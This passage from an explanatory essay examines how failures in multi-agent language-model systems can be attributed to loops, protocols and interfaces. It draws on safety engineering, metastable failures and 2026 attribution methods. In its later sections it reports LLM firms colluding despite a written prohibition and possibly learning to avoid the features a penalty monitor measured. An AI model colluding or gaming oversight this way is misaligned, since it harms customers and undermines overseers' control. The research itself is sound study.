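Replaying the other actions is also a problem because the agents can't respond to the change. If you replaced one of the booksellers' early prices with a sensible one and replayed all the later prices, the book would still end up at $23.7 million. Only the last price would make a difference, so it would get the entire score for a spiral that took many rounds. Shah's method avoids this by letting the agent decide again after each change.

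Some results suggest that interactions mattered. In the economy, replacing three random actions with safe ones raised the risk for four of the five models, by 86% with Qwen-Plus. Steady spending may be safe if everyone does it, but a sudden switch by one agent can be a shock to the others. Scores for single actions don't show which combinations raise the risk.

A later paper with the same corresponding author, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), found that the apparent importance of a few agents can depend on which agents are studied. It applied a related method to public data on 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. On one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the score. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same follower groups accounted for 48%. The scores come from a formula based on followers, posts and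 replies, and the paper does not present them as estimates of what would have happened without a given user.

Lewontin had similarly argued that the shares attributed to genes and environment depend on the population studied. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with fowl that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains would attribute the yellow legs to genes, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed would attribute them to diet.

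### What interaction scores cost

Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and each additional agent doubles the number. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) notes that n(n + 1)/2 scores are enough if you ignore interactions among three or more players. That is 55 scores for ten agents, but still 57,291 for the 338 actions of an economy run.

Language models don't always act the same way twice, so each combination needs many runs. If you run each of the four combinations for one pair 100 times and the success rates are near 50%, each rate has a standard error of 0.05 and the interaction index has one of 0.10. That is precise enough to detect an index of −2 but not a subtle effect. Testing every pair among ten agents this way, with the other eight unchanged, would take 5,600 runs. The runs also need a simulated environment if the agents' actions have real consequences, such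 as payments. Shah used mock tools for this reason.

Individual scores are sometimes enough, so the extra work of measuring interactions isn't always justified. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a single agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On one set of questions, a formula with a separate score for each part explained 92% of the variation in results. It also predicted combinations left out of the calculation better than a formula that included pairs of parts, because the second formula had too many scores to estimate from 32 results. Parts of one agent may interact less than separate agents do, so this finding may not apply to systems of several agents.

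A quicker check is to test each change alone and then all the changes together. In the payment example, the separate changes are worth 1 each, but together they are worth 0 instead of 2, so they must interact. For ten agents, this means testing 12 combinations, including the original system, instead of 1,024. The check can miss interactions that cancel each other out, and it doesn't show which agents are involved.

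## How can a failure be attributed to a loop, a protocol or an interface?

To trace the failure to the missing unit in the payment message, an investigator needs a method that allows for causes other than an agent or an action. Safety engineers and the operators of large computer services have such methods, and several papers from 2026 describe attempts at similar ones for language-model agents.

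### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate, whether or not any part has broken.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the basic control loop. A *controller*, such as a program or a manager, takes *control actions* that affect a process and receives *feedback* about it. The feedback shapes the controller's *process model*, which is its picture of the process's state, and the controller chooses its next action based on that picture. In Thomas's example, a spacecraft's computer disables the thrusters in mid-air because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft has landed. This is probably how NASA lost Mars Polar Lander. An investigator who uses STAMP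 asks how the process model came to be wrong.

STAMP comes with two methods. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST) explains an accident afterwards. STPA has four steps, according to Thomas's 2020 edition of *STPA Introduction*. Here they are for the drug company whose writer, reviewer and publisher put out a leaflet with an outdated dose:

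1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The loss to prevent is harm to a patient from a wrong dose. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to that loss, is a leaflet online with a dose the company no longer recommends. The system includes the three agents, the product database and the staff who set doses.
2. Model the control structure. The publisher controls which leaflets are online, and the reviewer's approval is its only feedback about a draft. The reviewer learns about doses from the database, which receives changes from the staff at the end of each month.
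3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four kinds of unsafe control action. All four are possible here:

| Kind of unsafe control action | In the leaflet pipeline |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The publisher puts out no corrected leaflet after the company lowers the dose |
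| An unsafe action happens | The publisher puts a leaflet with the old dose online |
| A safe action comes too early or too late | The publisher puts out a leaflet with the new dose before the change takes effect |
| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The publisher keeps an old leaflet online after the dose has changed |

In the loss scenario behind Tuesday's leaflet, the publisher treated the reviewer's approval as proof that the dose was current, although the reviewer had only compared the draft with the database.

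A CAST investigation would start from Tuesday's leaflet and address many of the same questions. The investigator collects the facts, models the controls that should have prevented the accident, and asks why each person's or program's action made sense at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole and recommends changes.

Either analysis could find that, until the end of the month, no path carries a dose change to any agent that could act on it. This finding is more useful than attributing the failure to all the participating agents together, as Reid and colleagues do when causes are diffuse, because it identifies a missing path that could be built.

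The table also shows a danger that doesn't appear in Tuesday's trace. Leaflets that were correct when published became wrong on Monday, and they would stay online even if the reviewer started checking every new draft against the latest notices.

The company can test the finding. If it updates the database immediately and leaves the three agents as they are, the next leaflet should have the right dose. If it replaces all three with better models that receive the same information, the leaflet should still be wrong. STPA needs an accurate description of who controls what and who passes information to whom, but it doesn't need a trace of a failed run.

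*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. The paper points out that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Its analysis covers only one simple control loop and leaves systems with several AI agents to future work.

### Loops that outlast their trigger

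In a *metastable failure*, a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions, often retries, keep it there after the disturbance has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the pattern.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, oldest first, and users make 70 new requests a second. If a user's app gets no answer within one second, it resends the request, up to two times. The server cannot detect when an app has given up, so it also processes abandoned requests. The server then halts for ten seconds.

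| Per second | Before the halt | During the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| All requests, including retries | 70 | up to 210 | 210 |
| Requests the server can handle | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Answers that arrive in time | 70 | 0 | 0 |

When the server comes back, 1,890 requests are waiting, or 19 seconds of work. Every new request therefore times out and is sent twice more. The queue grows by 110 requests a second, and the server spends all its time on requests that have already timed out. The outage doesn't end by itself, even though user demand hasn't increased.

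Without retries, only 700 requests would be waiting, and the queue would shrink by 30 a second. Answers would arrive in time again after 20 seconds. So the halt, which may well be a component fault, accounts for about half a minute of the outage. The retries account for the rest, even though both the apps and the server follow their specifications.

Bronson and co-authors therefore regard the sustaining loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. Many triggers can lead to the same state. In the example, any disturbance that makes the queue long enough will trigger the failure, such as a short burst of popularity. With two retries per request, the system is at risk whenever users make more than about 33 new requests a second, even if it has run at 70 a second for years.

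This diagnosis needs measurements of traffic and waiting times, but not the content of any message. It is also unusually easy to test, because if the diagnosis is right, the system should recover when an engineer switches off the retries during the outage and changes nothing else. Amazon's engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they turned off the automatic removal of machines.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures. It also reproduced several types in test applications, which investigators of a single accident can rarely do.

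Leveson's school would accept the loop as an explanation but not the term "root cause". In *STPA Day 2*, Thomas (2015) warns of "root cause seduction", where believing that an accident has one root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They then fix symptoms, and the same accident happens again. The retry loop supports part of this warning because it has several causes. Fewer retries, more capacity or a way for apps to cancel abandoned requests would each break it. The loop is still a better explanation than the halt, because preventing one halt leaves the system open to the next disturbance.

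### Mismatches between systems

Engineers have also studied failures at the interfaces between separately developed programs. In *Fail through the Cracks* (2023), Lilia Tang and co-authors examined 120 such failures among seven open-source systems that companies often run together in the cloud. In each case they looked for the discrepancy between the two systems, because they held that studying one system alone can't explain these failures.

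About half of the failures involved data, for instance when two systems interpreted the same value differently. About a third involved configuration and monitoring, and the rest involved the commands one system uses to direct another. Most repairs were in the code that one system uses to connect to the other, but that doesn't prove the connecting code was at fault.

The payment in the wrong unit would fit the data category, and the answer would be a pair of assumptions: A sends cents, and B expects dollars. An investigator needs the code or documentation of both systems to find these assumptions. Anyone can test the answer by sending values across the interface and checking whether both systems interpret them the same way. Tang and co-authors did this for two of the systems, Spark and Hive, and found 15 further discrepancies.

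### One model in five arrangements

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute differences in performance to how agents are connected. They define a *coordination layer* by seven choices: what each agent receives and produces, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their answers, when it stops, and what it does if an agent fails.

The experiment with 100 prediction-market questions used Claude Opus 4.6 in all five arrangements, with the same sampling temperature, tools, shared part of the prompt and limit of 1,500 tokens per reply. Web search was off. These controls matter because an arrangement that gives its agents more documents may do better for that reason alone. Role instructions and total computation varied between arrangements.

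The researchers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of these, the Brier score, splits into three parts:

score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every arrangement. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often such events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't.

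| Arrangement | Score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Separate agents, answers pooled | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Agents that criticise each other | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Agents that must converge | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

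No arrangement beat the market's own price, which scored 0.152 and was visible to the agents. The cost differences are easier to trust than the score differences, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that settling the comparisons with forced convergence would take about 500 questions, and that settling most of the others would take up to about 2,500.

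They predicted a pattern of calibration and discrimination for each arrangement before the experiment, and they count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. They correctly predicted that agents forced to converge would discriminate poorly, but they also predicted that these agents' calibration error would be very low relative to the point where they converged. Their calibration error was the highest of the five. They predicted a low calibration error for the planner too, but it was the second highest.

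The design is more valuable than these results. It checks whether the same agents do acceptably in another arrangement across a whole set of tasks, which is the third part of the test for an interaction failure. It can show that an arrangement tends to make forecasts worse, but not why a particular run went wrong.

### Handoffs as evidence, steps as answers

Methods for explaining individual failed runs increasingly examine the links between agents, but most still attribute the failure to a step. When Liao and colleagues limited their method to steps picked from persistent loops, it found the step that annotators had labelled as the cause in 13.5% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 1.7% of runs by the hand-built team. These low rates don't show that loops rarely cause failures, because annotators had to label a step even where a loop was the better explanation.

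*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from a run's final result and works backwards, following records of one agent handing work to another and numbers and phrases that recur in different steps. A language model then reads the selected steps, with cross-references between them, and picks one as the source of the failure. The method was about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative in each of four main tests, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. This suggests that handoffs are a good guide to which steps an investigator should read.

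*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) inspects the handoffs between steps. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. BLADE compares what an agent received with what it did, and gives the handoff one of nine labels. Three labels mean BLADE found no problem. Four mean the receiving agent may have introduced an error, for instance by misinterpreting its source or adopting an unverified claim. The other two mean the agent passed on an existing error or repaired one.

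These labels contain useful information about the handoffs. Adding them raised the accuracy of the final answer by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on four sets of runs. Adding information about which steps depended on which had mixed effects. Attaching the dependencies and labels to the wrong pairs of steps lowered accuracy.

However, all nine labels describe what the receiving agent did with its source. In the payment example, BLADE would probably label B as having misinterpreted the number or adopted it without checking. It has no label for a message that left out something the receiving agent needed, and its final output is still a single agent and a single step.

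### Methods that name a missing link

*Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to attributing a failure to the link between agents. Its method, MASH, automatically improves a system's *harness*, the rules and code that govern how agents use tools, exchange information and stop. MASH doesn't change the models, the basic roles or the permitted connections between agents.

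For each failure, a language model records which decision failed, what information it required, what it received and what was missing. It then traces the missing information back to where it first disappeared. In the payment example, the failed decision is B's payment. It required an amount and a unit, but B received only the number 5000, and the unit was missing from A's message onward. This describes the defect without having to decide whether A or B was at fault.

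Lin and colleagues also classify defects at three levels, named after the parts of a network diagram. They compared MASH with Meta-Harness, an earlier method that focuses on individual agents. The counts below show how many imperfect runs had each kind of defect, totaled over four benchmarks. One run can have several kinds.

| Level | What went wrong | Meta-Harness | MASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | An agent did its own work badly, given what it received | 321 | 299 |
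| Edge | A request or result left out information that the exchange required | 199 | 147 |
| Graph | The team left work unassigned, ignored a contribution or stopped too early | 264 | 192 |

The missing unit would be an edge defect. The outdated leaflet would probably be a graph defect, because the missing check was unassigned work. The deadlock between the two purchasing agents would probably also be a graph defect if their team stops without a signed contract.

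These counts still don't show how many failures had no faulty agent. If an agent leaves out the reporting year when its instructions require it with every revenue figure, the failure is both an edge defect and a component fault. The labels also come mainly from language models. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately labelled a sample, with a reported agreement between the two models of 0.81 to 0.85 (kappa). People settled the models' disagreements and checked ten runs on which the models agreed, confirming 28 of 30 labels.

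MASH tests its diagnoses by applying each proposed change separately, running the old and new systems on the same tasks, and keeping the change only if the score improves. On a set of financial research tasks, the average score rose from 40.0 to 52.0. Systems also did better when MASH could make changes at all three levels than when it could change only individual agents. Restricting each proposed change to one level, whichever level that was, lowered the score by less than a point, which is within the normal variation between runs. But a change can raise the score even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

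Other work from 2026 names different things:

- *Dittany* (2026) describes a system that compares the results a task requires with those the agents have produced and the work still planned. If planned work can still supply a missing result, the system waits or reschedules. If a prerequisite is missing, it repairs the plan. This would catch the unowned dose check only if somebody had listed a current dose among the requirements.
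- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit" and recommends recording the boundary between components where a failure began. If the trace doesn't settle this, the investigator leaves the question open and states which observation is missing. The book-length guide also describes a scheme that sorts 41 types of failure by the interaction where the fault originates and the component that owns the repair.
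- *Concordat* (2026) turns an agent's protocol into rules that the software enforces, by changing which tools it offers the model on each turn.

Concordat builds on *session types*, which specify the permitted sequence of messages, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end". A monitor that enforces such a sequence can identify the exact rule that a message broke. But an agent that breaks a rule is usually at fault. In the payment example, both agents would comply with the rules, because 5000 is a valid integer. Some protocols can still prevent interaction failures. If the two purchasing agents' rules come from one agreed sequence of messages, one of the agents has to send first.

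### How good is the evidence?

None of these papers compares link-level and agent-level diagnoses of the same failed runs by repairing what each diagnosis identifies. BLADE, CoLFA and Liao and colleagues' method were all compared with agent-level methods on the same runs, but only on finding the labelled step. Lin and colleagues ran MASH and its competitors on the same tasks, but each method produced a different system with its own failures, and the final scores reflect the quality of the repairs as well as the diagnoses.

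Scoring a link-level answer would also require labels that don't exist yet. The benchmark by In and colleagues already accepts several answers for one failure and could be extended to accept a link or a missing check. Annotators would then have to decide when "the message had no unit" and "the agents had no shared format" count as the same answer.

Tetteh and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared hazard analyses by different language models. Their tool first matched items by identifier, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. They then switched to comparing the words in each item. A further check, which compared meanings, found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than the word comparison did, so an agreement score can depend as much on the matching rule as on the analyses.

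The findings also depend on the analyst. Tetteh and colleagues had pairs of models analyse the safety of the tool itself and checked how many of eight known governance principles they recovered. The stronger pair recovered all eight and the weaker pair three. Human analysts may differ less, but they also have to choose a method. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists four methods, including CAST, that accident researchers have widely used since the turn of the century.

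In the leaflet pipeline, the finding depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the boundary includes only the three agents and the database, everything inside it is consistent, and the missing path doesn't appear in the model because the staff's decision on Monday is outside. If the analyst draws the boundary widely enough, some missing feedback can nearly always be found, especially after an accident. Because this explanation is so easy to reach, analysts should add the missing path and rerun the same agents before accepting it.

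## Is there always a faulty part if one looks hard enough?

A sceptic can say that the investigators in every case so far examined the wrong part. The payment agents' specifications left out the unit, the booksellers' programs had no maximum price, and whoever assembled the leaflet pipeline forgot to include a check of doses against the latest notices. On this view, the investigators found no faulty component only because they stopped too early, and a more thorough search would have found a bad specification, an inattentive agent or a careless designer.

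A sceptic might argue that every interaction failure is a component fault for which nobody has written the rule yet. The history of out-of-office programs gives this view some support. Until 2004, two of these programs could answer each other forever while both worked correctly. Then a standard required them to mark their replies and ignore marked ones, which made any program that kept the loop going faulty.

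The objection is persuasive partly because it is hard to test. Anyone who knows how a failure ended can think of a rule that would have prevented it. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for diagnoses. Whether agents broke a collective rule can be answered yes, no or unknown, and the answer must be based on the records of the run, even when the researchers introduced the disturbance themselves. The claim that there must be a fault somewhere also needs evidence showing which part was faulty and why.

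### Was the specification at fault?

A missing requirement is a defect in a component's specification if the author could have written the requirement without knowing the other components. "Every amount must have a unit" and a maximum price for a book both pass this test easily, so the sceptic is right that leaving out either one is a defect.

Other requirements depend on which other agents are present. In the server experiment, nine agents would have finished more jobs if each had chosen the bigger server with probability 3/4 than if all had gone there. But six agents following that rule would finish only about 5.8 jobs on average, while they could finish all six if they all went to the bigger server. Nobody can pick the right probability for one agent without knowing how many others there are and how they choose.

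Adding a sanity check does not always help, and can even cause a failure. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes one such case. Spark, a data-processing system, checked that the size of every file was at least zero. HDFS, the storage system it was reading from, gives compressed files a size of −1, so Spark's jobs crashed. Spark's developers changed the check to allow −1. They could not have worked out from Spark's purpose alone that −1 was valid, and other programs that read from HDFS may still have the same problem.

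Failures with no faulty part are fairly common among large outages. Of 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Tang and colleagues attributed 11 to mismatches in which neither system was faulty by its own specification. The reports gave few technical details, so this count relies partly on the researchers' judgement. Among the 115 open-source failures that had a repair, 40% of the repairs only added or improved checks or error handling and left the interaction unchanged.

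A stricter specification can sometimes prevent a failure without any knowledge of the other components, but it also rules out useful behavior. If all three networks in the routing example always preferred their direct routes, they would never oscillate, but they would give up better routes in every arrangement that would have worked anyway. A designer could also stop the leak of customer records by letting no agent read them, so Spera goes too far in arguing that better component design cannot fix the problem of agents reaching a forbidden capability together. But a designer who didn't know that another agent could send email would have no reason to do this, and an agent meant to answer customers' questions might be useless without the records.

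Adding a rule against the behaviour can also turn a failure into a fault without preventing it. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, pairs of language models ran competing firms and often divided the market between them. Collusion reached the most severe of four levels in 50% of 90 runs. When every agent's prompt included a written prohibition, it reached that level in 44.4% of 90 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents that colluded despite the prohibition were breaking their instructions, so the sceptic could now point to a faulty part, although customers would have been little better off.

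### Should an agent have noticed?

An investigator can judge whether an agent was inattentive by listing what it had received before it acted and asking what a competent agent would have done with only that information.

Some failures among agents are clearly component faults. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts failures between agents with private information into 20 types. In one, an agent never contacts a listed partner that holds material the task needs. In another, an agent has every premise of a contradiction in its own record but never draws the conclusion that should have limited its actions. Such faults may become rarer, since newer models have handled contradictory orders better than older ones.

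The case is less clear for a Google system that sets quotas for other services. A monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage for the company's User-ID system. The quota system treated this as the expected load and cut the User-ID system's quota, which led to a major outage. Tang and colleagues classify this as a mismatch between correct systems. But a person would probably have doubted that nobody was using Google's User-ID system, so the sceptic can reasonably argue that a part was faulty.

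The leaflet reviewer had no such clue, because the draft and the database agreed. It could have asked whether the database was up to date, but an agent that questions everything it has been told to rely on will never finish a leaflet. If agents were at fault for skipping checks nobody had assigned to them, all three agents in the pipeline would be at fault for the old dose, and the company still would not know what to change.

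An agent may also detect that something is wrong without being able to tell what. Every half-second, Flink, another data-processing system, requested computing slots from a resource manager called YARN, including any it had already requested but not yet received. When a job needed many slots, YARN took longer than half a second to answer, so the repeated requests grew into the thousands and overloaded it. Flink could detect that no answer had come, but not that YARN was still working on the earlier requests. In May 2019 Flink's developers made the interval adjustable, which only made the overload less likely. In November they rewrote how Flink starts its slots so that it no longer depended on a quick answer.

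Noticing a problem doesn't help if everybody notices it and reacts the same way. In the commuting experiment, drivers who received no daily message could tell that their road was crowded, but they couldn't know in advance who else would switch, and nearly all of them moved to the other road together.

### Was the designer of the whole at fault?

If the specifications were reasonable and the agents competent, the sceptic can still blame whoever put the system together. That requires such a person or organisation to exist. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents have in common:

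| Setting | Example | Who could have foreseen the failure? | Who can repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The leaflet pipeline | The organisation, if it tests the whole system | The organisation |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The participants together, or whoever runs the marketplace | Whoever sets the rules, and each participant for its own agents |
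| Nobody governs the whole | Independent networks on the internet | Possibly nobody, because no participant sees enough | Participants who voluntarily adopt a common standard |

The objection mostly succeeds when one organisation governs every agent. The drug company decided what each agent would check and when the database would update, and it can change both. The company could itself count as a faulty component if we treat it as a part whose specification is to make the whole system work. By that definition, every failure of a designed system has a faulty part, so the label doesn't help an engineer decide what to change.

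An organisation may also be wrong about which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers starts interacting with an outside agent as soon as a customer uses it through an AI browser.

Organisations that share rules can't inspect each other's agents. Even with a common message format, two companies' agents can both fill in a field called "deadline" and mean different things by it. Whoever wrote the rules may be at fault for not defining the word. But a participant that sees a problem coming often can't solve it alone. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that told its own agent to hold back would mainly leave more for the others.

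There may be no designer to blame when nobody governs the whole system. The operators of the three networks chose their preferences separately, and nobody approved the combination. The sceptic could blame the routing protocol's designers for allowing such preferences. That may be fair, but the sceptic would then be conceding that the defect was in the rules for how the networks interact.

### Testing the assembled system

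If a failure appears only when agents interact, the organisation has to test them together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this in stages, from simulation to deployment. The Gradient Institute's 2026 report also recommends deliberately disrupting the system, for example with delayed replies, missing agents or tools that contradict each other, to see whether it contains the problem, amplifies it or recovers.

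The tests also need many rounds. A single round of the booksellers' repricing would have looked like an ordinary mark-up.

Some evidence suggests that such tests find problems that component tests miss. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved the other systems it depends on. Their own test of Spark with Hive, a data warehouse, exposed 15 discrepancies despite earlier repairs to the connection. Developers acknowledged nine but confirmed only two as bugs.

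Researchers are also trying to find dangerous combinations before they occur in use. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) tests whether individually acceptable changes to an agent's software become unsafe together. In its banking test, trusted users ask for a refund calculation and no attacker is involved. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) looks for self-sustaining cascades by injecting faults and piecing together how they spread.

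A test can still miss a great deal. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, that identical starts can end differently, and that the agents may change after the test. Testing across organisations also requires the other organisations to take part. If they won't, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating their agents, perhaps with copies of one's own. Such copies can mislead, because an agent may behave differently with a copy of itself than with other agents, as the pricing algorithm UCB did.

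### Deciding in advance who answers for a failure

If the drug company followed Reid and colleagues' advice to assign accountability in advance, it might make one manager answerable for every published dose. That manager would have a good reason to ask who checks the latest notices.

Organisations can specify in their agreement whose interpretation of the rules is final. Otherwise repairs may stall while each side insists, perhaps correctly, that its own agent did as instructed. Each organisation can also cryptographically sign its own logs. Signing commits the organisation to that account of events, though it doesn't prove that the logged actions happened.

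When nobody governs the whole system, even finding an agent's owner can be difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Reid and colleagues report no measurements of whether assigning accountability prevents failures. Its clearest benefit is that somebody has to act after one.

### Brakes in the shared environment

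Each agent in a loop may have no reason to stop, so the mechanism that stops the loop often has to be in the market, queue or platform they share. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic limits that slow every agent down when total use passes a threshold and pause the system if that isn't enough. Trading halts on stock exchanges are a familiar model for this. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

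The best experimental evidence is for penalties. In a third version of the *Institutional AI* market, a program with fixed rules monitored what the firms produced and could issue warnings, fine a firm 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, compared with 44.4% under the written prohibition, and average collusion fell with all six combinations of models. The program imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the result provides little evidence about halts.

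These figures may overstate the program's benefit. It penalised firms for specialising in particular goods and for dominating the market, and the researchers graded collusion by the same two features, so firms may partly have learned to avoid the features being measured. Total profits fell by only 16%, and some of that fall came from the fines themselves. The market also had just two firms, and the researchers had adjusted the penalties in earlier trials.

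A brake also needs an operator, and Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across many platforms. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator who tried would have.

### What survives the objection

Some systems fail even though every component acted competently on the information it had and met a specification that was reasonable to write without knowing about the other components. Explaining such a failure requires describing how the components affect each other. Whoever combined them may still be responsible.

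This version excludes several cases. It excludes the payment in the wrong unit because any specification for handling money should mention units. The same gap appears in two specifications, though, so the sceptic still has no reason to blame one agent. This version also excludes the runaway book price and the travel booking, because a rule to ask about missing details requires no knowledge of the other program. If the review board was right about the cause, it excludes the loss of Mars Polar Lander too, because the engineers already had the missing requirement and left it out. Agents that invent contact lists or forget whom they represent were already faulty under the original definition.

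The three networks and the agents that crowded onto one server remain examples of failure without a faulty component. So do the pricing algorithms that work well alone but keep prices high together, if low prices count as a goal of the market. The leaflet pipeline and Amazon's outage also remain examples, but in each case one company designed the system and is responsible for the result.
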